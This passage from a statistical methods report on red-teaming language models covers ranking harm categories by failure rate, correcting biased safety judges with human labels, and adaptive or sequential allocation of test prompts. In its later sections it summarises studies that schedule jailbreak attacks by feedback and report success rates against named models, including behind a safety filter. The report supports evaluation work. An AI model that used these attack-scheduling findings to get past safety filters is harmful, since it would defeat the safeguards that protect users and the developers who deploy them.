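The 4.5-point difference comes entirely from the judge, so adding prompts will not remove it. If nine categories are like the first and one is like the second, MCB with about 2,150 prompts per category has a 90% chance of identifying that one as the worst (own calculation).

The error can also hide a category that really is worse. At a specificity of 0.99, a category's observed failure rate exceeds 14.4% only if its true rate is above 15%.

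When failures are uncommon, a judge's specificity affects the observed failure rate much more than its sensitivity does, because most outputs are harmless. At a true rate of 10%, a five-point difference in specificity moves the observed rate by 4.5 points, while the same difference in sensitivity moves it by half a point. False alarms do more damage when each prompt gets several attempts. If a prompt counts as a failure when the judge flags any of five responses, a judge with a specificity of 0.99 wrongly fails 4.9% of prompts whose responses are all harmless, and one with a specificity of 0.94 wrongly fails 26.6% (own calculations, assuming independent errors).

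Judging errors do much less harm when their rates are the same in every category. The observed gap in failure rates between two categories is then the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), so the order of the categories stays the same as long as that factor is positive. However, more prompts are needed. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.94, identifying a category that fails 20% of the time among nine others that fail 10% of the time takes about 870 prompts per category instead of 513 (own calculation).

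A team can't simply assume that a judge's error rates are equal across categories. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) checked an automated judge against 600 human labels in five areas of severe misuse. The judge wrongly flagged 5 of 66 harmless outputs about chemical threats and none of 92 about cyberattacks. It missed 20 of 60 harmful outputs about biology and 5 of 44 about cyberattacks. If the measured error rates were exact, a true failure rate of 10% would appear as 14.9% for chemical threats and 8.9% for cyberattacks (own calculation). But the counts are small, and neither difference would remain significant after correcting for all ten pairs of areas. For two of the four models, the researchers also balanced the sample by the judge's verdict, so the error rates among ordinary outputs may differ.

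Adding more automated judges is not a dependable solution. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with human labels on outputs from several attacks and models, and found that their accuracy varied by subject. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

### Correcting the rates with human labels

If the sensitivity and specificity in each category are known, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

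p = (q + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, this correction turns both 9.9% and 14.4% back into 10%. *ScopeBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents stay within authorised limits, applies the correction to its judge's verdicts. It uses error rates measured in a pilot audit and presents the corrected figures only as a sensitivity analysis.

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the rate without estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. The team runs the judge on all N outputs in a category and has people label a random sample of them. In its simplest form, the corrected rate is

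judge's rate on all outputs + (human rate − judge's rate on the labeled sample).

Suppose the judge flags 14.4% of all outputs in the second category. In a random sample of 100, it flags 15 and people find 10 harmful. The correction is −5 points, and the corrected rate is 9.4%. A refined version multiplies both of the judge's rates by a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the data. The weight is near 1 for an accurate judge and near 0 for a useless one. When it is near 0, the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

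The sample has to be random within each category and include outputs the judge did not flag. To save effort, *A Coin Flip for Safety* had people label only outputs that another judge had already flagged, so its labels cannot show how many harmful outputs that judge missed. Arawjo, whose package *evalstats* implements prediction-powered inference, says the labeled sample must also exclude outputs used to tune the judge. Otherwise, the judge will look more accurate than it is.

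A judge that agrees well with people can still need the correction. In Arawjo's simulations of biased judges with yes-or-no verdicts, about 37% of tests where no difference existed gave false positives even at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, usually described as "almost perfect" agreement. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance over the whole dataset, so it can be high even when the remaining errors all favour one group.

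Arawjo also gives a real-data example that closely resembles a comparison of categories. Six language models graded 860 student essays on four topics, and their average scores had a kappa of 0.66 with human raters. In the raw model scores, the topics differed significantly (p = 0.0002), as did three of the six pairs of topics. The human ratings of all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The models had mainly overrated one topic. With 30 human labels per topic, the corrected test gave p = 0.31. Over 300 random choices of which essays to label, it found a difference 5% of the time.

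To use MCB, a team replaces the observed rates with the corrected ones and gives each category a standard error that includes the uncertainty in its correction. Unequal standard errors again require a separate margin for each pair of categories, with a critical value of 2.53 for ten categories. Combining the two methods is this report's own adaptation, and a team with few labels should check it by simulation.

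Suppose the team in the example has 2,150 outputs per category and labels 100 of them. The standard error of the difference between the two categories grows from 1.0 to 2.6 points, and the margin from 2.4 to 6.6 points. The expected lead falls from 4.5 points to zero, so MCB will usually keep both categories as candidates (own calculations).

### What the labels add to the budget

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per group and reports no corrected results below 15. For uncommon failures, 30 labels are too few. If the true failure rate is 10% and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.99, a random sample of 30 outputs has a 56% chance of containing no judge errors (own calculation). The method then makes no allowance for judge errors. Arawjo suggests adding two pseudo-observations to each group's labels, one false alarm and one missed harm, and reporting that this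 was done.

To plan a larger sample, a team can work out how many human-labeled outputs would give the same precision as the corrected estimate. Arawjo gives this effective sample size as

n_eff = n_lab/(1 − ρ²(1 − n_lab/N)),

where n_lab is the number of human labels and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. The naming formula gives the n_eff that each category needs. For yes-or-no verdicts,

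ρ² = p(1 − p)(sensitivity + specificity − 1)²/(q(1 − q)).

The table applies this to ten categories, one with a true failure rate of 20% and nine with 10%. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.94 in every category, but the team doesn't know that its error rates are the same across categories. The figures are for naming the worst category with a 5% error rate and 90% power (own calculations, using the same critical values as the earlier plans).

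| Outputs per category | Human labels per category | Human labels in total |
|---|---|---|
| 513 | 513 | 5,130 |
| 1,000 | 298 | 2,980 |
| 2,000 | 245 | 2,450 |
| No limit | 207 | 2,070 |

In the first row, people label every output, so the judge is unnecessary. Going from 513 to 1,000 outputs saves about 2,150 labels and leaves 2,980, but doubling the outputs again saves only 530 more. At two minutes per label, 2,980 labels take about 100 hours, compared with 171 hours for labeling everything in the first row. For chat models, the extra outputs probably cost less than the 71 hours of labeling they save. For computer-use agents, where each run can cost several dollars, labeling every output may be the better choice.

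The judge becomes less useful as failures become rarer. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which increases the effective sample size by about half, and not using a judge with a ρ² below 0.2. With a specificity of 0.94, ρ² is 0.52 at a true failure rate of 10%, but only 0.11 at 1%. Even with a specificity of 0.99, it falls from 0.80 to 0.42 between the same two rates (own calculations). To identify the worst category for rare harms, a team therefore needs either a much more specific judge or a very large number of human labels.

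### Disagreement over what counts as harmful

Prediction-powered inference corrects a judge towards whatever standard the human labelers apply. If two labelers have different standards, the method will produce two different failure rates, each correct by its own labeler's standard. Arawjo warns that the correction cannot resolve disagreements between people.

Many studies do not say what they count as harmful. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took one from earlier work or left the decision to the judge. Written standards also differ. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts malicious code as harmful even if it would not run, because the model was willing to comply. Timm and colleagues count a response as harmful only if it gives specific, usable guidance.

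The standard can also vary between categories within one study. For weapons and hacking, Wan and colleagues counted a response as harmful if it offered steps towards the goal, even if they might not work. For fake news and insults, the text had to be capable of causing harm, so obvious jokes did not count. One model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates. Two of the judges flagged it for violence, while two others treated it as parody. There are good reasons to be stricter about weapons, but if a team then names weapons as the worst category, that result is partly due to the stricter rule.

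Definitions of harm can influence the prompts as well as the verdicts. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then had a model write 22,500 attacks under varied instructions. Attacks written under instructions that explicitly defined the harm succeeded less often, although the judge stayed the same. The instructions came from only five templates, so other differences between the templates may explain part of the result.

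Human labelers also make ordinary mistakes, which are easier to fix. Timm and colleagues had reviewers look again at all 84 outputs on which the judge and the first human label disagreed, without showing them either verdict. The reviewers changed 18 of the human labels. Because this check left out the cases where judge and human agreed, it could only make the judge look more accurate. Rechecking a random sample of all labels would be fairer. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct for human errors too, if their rates are known and the judge and the labeler make their mistakes independently.

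When the dispute is about the standard itself, the team can have people label the same sample under each serious definition and run MCB once for each. This takes more labels but no new outputs. If MCB selects the same category every time, the team can state that it is the worst under all of those definitions. Each analysis can use the full 5% error rate, because the statement can be false only if MCB wrongly selects the category under a definition where it is not the worst. If MCB selects different categories, the team should report each result with its definition.

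## Moving the budget between categories during a campaign

A plan with a fixed sample size uses as many prompts on a clearly safe category as on each of the two that might be the worst. If a team checks the results during the campaign, it can drop the safe categories and stop when the answer is clear. This can save more than half the prompts, but only with a method that accounts for the repeated checks. Figures below without a named source were calculated for this report, under the same assumptions as for the planned campaign.

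### Stopping when one category pulls ahead

MCB's 5% error rate applies to a single analysis at a sample size chosen in advance. Suppose one of two deployment settings fails very slightly more often than the other. A team that analyzes the results once, at the end, names the wrong setting at most 5% of the time. If the team instead repeats the analysis after every tenth of the prompts and stops as soon as either setting leads by the required 1.645 standard errors, it names the wrong setting about 17% of the time. Each analysis is another chance for a lucky lead to cross the margin, and a team that stops there never runs the prompts that would have shrunk the lead. Dropping categories along the way causes the same problem, because each analysis is another chance to drop the worst one. Stopping for a reason unrelated to the results, such as a deadline, doesn't raise the error rate.

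*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) shows the effect of repeated testing in 1,000 simulated surveys with no real differences, each tested after every ten respondents from 100 up to 2,500. Ordinary tests gave far too many false positives, while tests designed for continuous monitoring kept the rate below 5%. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) points out that an ordinary test's false-positive rate rises to 100% when the sample size has no limit. This happens because one of two equal categories will eventually lead by chance by more than any fixed number of standard errors. That lead grows extremely slowly, so raising the threshold slightly as the data accumulate is enough to control the false-positive rate.

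### Sequential versions of MCB

Methods for dropping groups during an experiment are older than MCB. Paulson (1962), in *A Sequential Procedure for Comparing Several Experimental Categories*, eliminates inferior categories before the final stage and finds that this substantially reduces the average number of measurements. Hsu and Don Edwards published a sequential version of MCB in 1983, for use while data are still coming in. Edwards (1987), in *Extended-Paulson Sequential Selection*, used MCB's principles to improve on procedures like Paulson's. The improved procedure supports a stronger confidence statement than guarantees like Bechhofer's, and in large samples it needs no more data. But it assumes normal outcomes with a known, equal variance, and failure rates don't meet that assumption.

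For yes-or-no outcomes, Hoel and Sobel, in *Comparisons of Sequential Procedures for Selecting the Best Binomial Population*, describe a rule that needs only a running count. In red-team terms, the tester stays with a category as long as it keeps producing harmful outputs and moves to the next one after a harmless output. A category drops out when another has produced r more harmful outputs, where

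r = ln(2α/(k − 1))/ln(1 − Δ), rounded up.

With ten categories, a 5% error rate and a 10-point gap, the required lead r is 43 failures. The guarantee is the same as for picking the worst category. If the worst category fails at 55% and the others at 45%, the rule takes about 2,000 prompts, compared with 2,900 for a fixed sample. If the worst fails at 20% and the others at 10%, it takes about 3,500, compared with 1,470, because a lead of 43 builds up slowly when failures are uncommon. Hoel and Sobel had clinical trials in mind, where the main concern is giving fewer patients the poorer treatments.

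A simpler option is to plan a small number of looks at the data and divide the error rate among them. *Two-stage multiple comparisons with the best for computer simulation* (1995) gives two-stage procedures that produce MCB intervals. In *Let Them Peek*, Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026) develop designs for online experiments with a limited number of looks, and argue that these are more efficient than methods that allow unlimited monitoring. They also warn that the standard thresholds assume each batch of data is independent of the last, but results from successive days tend to be correlated. A red team has the same problem if one tester's related attempts are spread across several batches.

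### Best-arm identification

Computer scientists study the same question under the name *best-arm identification*. The "arms" are the levers of slot machines with unknown payout rates, and the player wants to find the best machine in as few pulls as possible. Jamieson and Nowak, in *Best-arm Identification Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits in the Fixed Confidence Setting*, review methods that name the best arm with a chosen error rate, however small the gap. The simplest is successive elimination. With categories as arms, it works as follows:

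1. Start with all k categories as candidates.
2. Run one new prompt in each remaining candidate.
3. When each candidate has had n prompts, compute r(n) = √(ln(π²kn²/(3α))/(2n)).
4. Give each candidate an interval from its observed failure rate minus r(n) to its observed rate plus r(n).
5. Rule out every candidate whose upper limit is at or below the lower limit of the leading candidate.
6. If one candidate remains, name it as the worst. Otherwise, return to step 2.

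The formula for r(n) comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that an observed rate is off by r or more to 2e^(−2nr²). Here that equals 6α/(π²kn²). Adding this up over every possible n gives α/k, because the sum of 1/n² is π²/6, and adding over the k categories gives α. With probability at least 1 − α, then, every interval is correct at every look, and the rule can't eliminate the worst category. This holds whenever the team decides to stop. (The version that Jamieson and Nowak tested leaves out the 2 in the denominator, which makes the intervals about 40% wider than yes-or-no outcomes require.)

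If the team can check the results after every prompt, separating two of ten categories whose failure rates differ by 10 percentage points typically takes about 4,700 prompts in each, at a 5% error rate. The one-stage plan needs 1,025. If the team limits itself to ten planned checks, it can replace π²kn²/(3α) with 20k/α, which reduces the number to about 1,660.

More refined methods need fewer samples in theory, but not always in practice. Jamieson and Nowak simulated a theoretically optimal method and found it barely better than sampling every arm equally with a valid stopping rule.

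Near-ties are a problem for all these methods, which may never distinguish two categories with equal rates. The algorithm in *Fixed Confidence Best Arm Identification in the Bayesian Setting* (2024) therefore has a second way to stop. It subtracts the highest lower limit among the candidates from the highest upper limit, and if the difference is small enough, it selects one of the remaining candidates at random. The algorithm relies on a known prior distribution for the true means, but a red team could borrow the idea and publish the remaining candidates once the differences between them are too small to matter.

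### A two-stage example

Suppose one of ten categories has a true failure rate of 30%, another has a rate of 20%, and the other eight have rates of 10%. To identify the worst category in a single stage, with a 5% error rate and 90% power, the team needs about 507 prompts per category, or roughly 5,100 in all. Only the 20% category is hard to distinguish from the worst, yet the eight 10% categories receive four-fifths of the prompts.

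The two-stage plan divides the error rate equally:

1. Run 150 prompts in each category, 1,500 in all.
2. Apply MCB at a 2.5% error rate, with a separate standard error for each pair, and drop every category it rules out.
3. Write fresh prompts for the survivors and apply MCB to those results alone, again at 2.5%.

For ten categories at the 2.5% level, the critical value d is 2.69. The margin between the 30% category and a 10% category is about 12 points. The true gap is 20 points, so the first stage rules out each of the eight safest categories about 96% of the time. The margin against the 20% category is 13.4 points, more than the true gap of 10, so that category is usually not ruled out.

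If two categories remain, the second stage is an ordinary comparison of two rates. For 90% power, it needs (0.21 + 0.16)(1.96 + 1.28)²/0.10², or about 389 prompts per category. This brings the campaign to about 2,300 prompts, less than half the one-stage total. In about a quarter of campaigns, the first stage leaves a single category, and the team can name it after 1,500 prompts. In about one in eight, at least one of the 10% categories remains too, and the total rises to 2,900 or more. The average is still about 2,300, and the team names the right category about 92% of the time.

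The plan's error rate is at most 5% because it can go wrong in only two ways, each with a probability of at most 2.5%. The first stage may drop the worst category, or the second may reach a false conclusion about the survivors. The second limit depends on using fresh prompts. A category may have survived the first stage because of a chance run of failures, and an ordinary analysis that pooled both stages would count that run again as evidence that the category is the worst. Using only new data in the second stage also lets the team choose that stage's sample size after seeing how many categories survive.

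The saving depends on how many categories are close to the worst. In the table, the worst category always fails at 30%, and the others fail at either 20% or 10%.

| Categories at 20% | Typical number of survivors | Two stages | One stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2,300 | 5,100 |
| 4 | 4 | 4,000 | 6,700 |
| 9 | 8 | 7,900 | 7,600 |

With nine close rivals, the first stage eliminates only about two, so the team gets little in return for running it. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on more efficient model evaluation, similarly concludes that sequential testing saves the most when the answer is easy to determine, and that close contenders may need almost the full test. Testing in stages also takes longer, because later prompts have to wait for earlier results.

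### Optimal computing budget allocation

Sometimes the total budget is fixed and the team only wants to pick a category. Optimal computing budget allocation (OCBA), which Chun-Hung Chen introduced in the mid-1990s for computer simulations, spreads a fixed number of trials so as to make a correct pick as likely as possible. It gives more trials to groups that are close to the leader or have noisy results. For two categories i and j other than the leader, the numbers of prompts follow the ratio

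nᵢ/nⱼ = (σᵢ/Δᵢ)²/(σⱼ/Δⱼ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of one outcome and Δ the distance behind the leader. The leader's own share is σ_b√(Σnᵢ²/σᵢ²), where σ_b is its standard deviation and the sum runs over all the other categories.

With the failure rates from the two-stage example and 1,500 prompts, OCBA would allocate about 570 prompts to the worst category, 440 to the runner-up and 60 to each of the other eight. This reduces the probability of picking the wrong category to about 0.01%, from 2.2% with an equal split of 150 prompts per category.

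That calculation uses the true failure rates, which the team doesn't know. In practice, OCBA starts with a small equal sample, estimates the rates, allocates some more prompts and repeats the process. But in 3.5% of campaigns, the 30% category will by chance produce two or fewer failures in its first 20 prompts. Its estimated rate would then be far below the leader's, so OCBA would give it few further prompts and the error could take a long time to correct.

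OCBA therefore uses a budget well but has no guaranteed error rate. How often it picks the right category depends on the unknown gaps between the categories' failure rates. Applying ordinary MCB to the resulting data doesn't provide a guarantee either, because the sample sizes depend on the results. A team that wants to report OCBA's pick as the most failure-prone category should test it against the others again with fresh prompts.

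### Two studies of red-team attempts guided by feedback

Red-team researchers already reallocate their attempts during testing, usually to get more harmful outputs from the same budget. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) divides attempts among ten styles of wording, each with its own trained prompt-writing model. After every attempt, a safety classifier judges the response, and an algorithm uses the verdicts to choose the next style. One version usually repeats the most successful style so far and occasionally tries another at random. A second version gives a bonus to styles it has tried less.

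The cleanest test of the allocation compares it with choosing styles at random. The test used Llama 3.1 8B, an older open model, with one attempt per request. With the trained prompt writers, the success rate was 55.8% for random choice and 58.7% for the allocation. These percentages fit a test set of 104 requests, so the difference is only three requests and could easily be chance. With an untrained prompt writer, the gain was larger, from 38.5% to 50.9%. The judge was a list of refusal phrases, which can greatly overstate harm.

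Ziakas and colleagues also suggest using the method as a diagnostic tool, arguing that the styles it chooses most often reveal a model's weaknesses, but their own results cast doubt on this. On three of the four models they analysed, the two versions of the algorithm favoured different styles. For GPT-4o, one version chose its favourite style 45.8% of the time, while the other chose that style only 7.3% of the time. At least one version's favourite must therefore be a poor guide to the model's greatest weakness.

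*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) allocates attempts among 30 existing attacks. For each of 100 harmful requests, a scheduler sets the order of the attacks, and testing stops at the first success or after five attempts. The study compares a fixed order, based on each attack's past success rate on 50 other requests, with several alternatives. One alternative, Thompson sampling, draws a plausible success rate for each attack from the evidence so far, tries the attacks in order of those draws, and updates the evidence after each request. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2.

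| Condition | First attempt, fixed order | First attempt, feedback | Within five, fixed order | Within five, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 36.0% | 43.2% | 77.0% | 77.6% |
| With a safety filter | 3.0% | 5.4% | 19.0% | 25.4% |
| No past records (random order) | 5.0% | 40.0% | 19.0% | 64.0% |

Feedback helped most when past records were missing, and it could lower the success rate when good records were available. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Thompson sampling succeeded on the first attempt 86.2% of the time, compared with 92.0% for the fixed order, because it spent some attempts exploring. The scheduler that did best behind the safety filter, with 34.6% success within five attempts, also used a language model to judge which attack suited each request.

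### Finding failures and finding the worst category

A scheduler that maximises successful attacks should use the most failure-prone category as much as possible. To identify that category, a team also needs a precise estimate of the runner-up's failure rate. With 1,000 prompts and two categories that fail at 30% and 20%, for example, the team needs enough prompts in the second category to distinguish the two rates, even though using more in the first would produce more successful attacks.

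| Prompts (worst, runner-up) | Expected failures | Expected lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 950, 50 | 295 | 1.7 |
| 500, 500 | 250 | 3.7 |

The unequal split finds 45 more failures, but it leaves it unclear which of the two categories is worse. Jamieson and Nowak likewise observe that algorithms designed to collect rewards sample the best arm far more often than the second best, while one designed to identify the best arm samples the leader and its closest challenger equally. Elimination can serve either purpose. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes a version that alternates between two arms until their confidence intervals separate, then plays only the better one. A red team that only wanted to know which category is worse would stop when the intervals separate.

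The share of the budget that a category attracts is a poor measure of how failure-prone it is. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses Thompson sampling to move tests among 12 risk categories. In one set of experiments, the system ran most of its tests on poor judgment of uncertainty and on errors that build on earlier errors, but the highest failure rate was for false or improper claims about the model's own identity, which received fewer tests. Zhang and colleagues state that their rates describe what the search discovered, not how often failures occur in use.

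### Bias in the observed rates

Moving the budget also biases the observed failure rates, even when a category's true rate never changes. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, show that the direction of the bias depends on which decisions the results influence. If categories with more failures get more prompts, observed rates tend to be too low. Suppose a category's true failure rate is 10%, and the team runs 20 prompts, adding 80 more only if at least three of them fail. The observed rate then averages 7.9%, because a low rate in the first 20 prompts is left as it is, while the extra prompts usually bring a high one back toward 10%.

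Stopping because of a high result biases the estimate upward instead. If a tester stops at the first harmful output and estimates the rate as one divided by the number of attempts, a formula from Shin and colleagues gives an average estimate of 25.6% for a true rate of 10%. Reporting the category with the highest observed rate also raises the estimate, so the overall bias can be upward or downward. In the two-stage plan, the second-stage results estimate each surviving category's failure rate better than the pooled data do. Successive elimination remains valid because its intervals allow for every possible sample size.

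Stopping at the first success also makes later attacks look weaker than they are when several attacks share the same requests. Suppose any attack succeeds 80% of the time on half the requests and 20% of the time on the other half. An attack that always goes first succeeds 50% of the time. An equally good attack that always goes second sees only the requests on which the first failed, most of them hard, and succeeds 32% of the time. The scheduling study avoids this problem in its fixed order by taking past success rates from a separate set of requests. If a team instead ranked attacks by their results during such a run, the ranking would mostly reflect the order in which the attacks were tried.

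These calculations still assume that each category, or each kind of request, has a constant failure rate, which is also untrue when testers adapt their prompts. Suppose two categories are equally vulnerable, and the failure rate in each climbs steadily from 10% to 30% over its first 200 prompts, as the testers learn what works, and then stays at 30%. If early luck results in 400 prompts going to one category and 50 to the other, their observed rates will average 25% and 12.5%. That difference is 2.4 standard errors, about the lead needed to name the worst of ten categories with MCB. Wider intervals don't solve this, because the prompts no longer come from a fixed population and the observed rate partly measures how much practice the testers have had.

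The skill of the prompt writer can matter more than practice. Zhang and colleagues tested the model Kimi K2.6 with prompts written by seven models. The average failure rate ranged from 12.7% with the least effective writer to 57.8% with the most effective.

A team can still use adaptive testing to discover attacks if it keeps that work separate from the comparison. It can explore every category to the same extent, then fix how it writes prompts and how many attempts it makes per prompt, and run the two-stage plan on new prompts. The failure rates will then measure how vulnerable each category is to testers with that much preparation.
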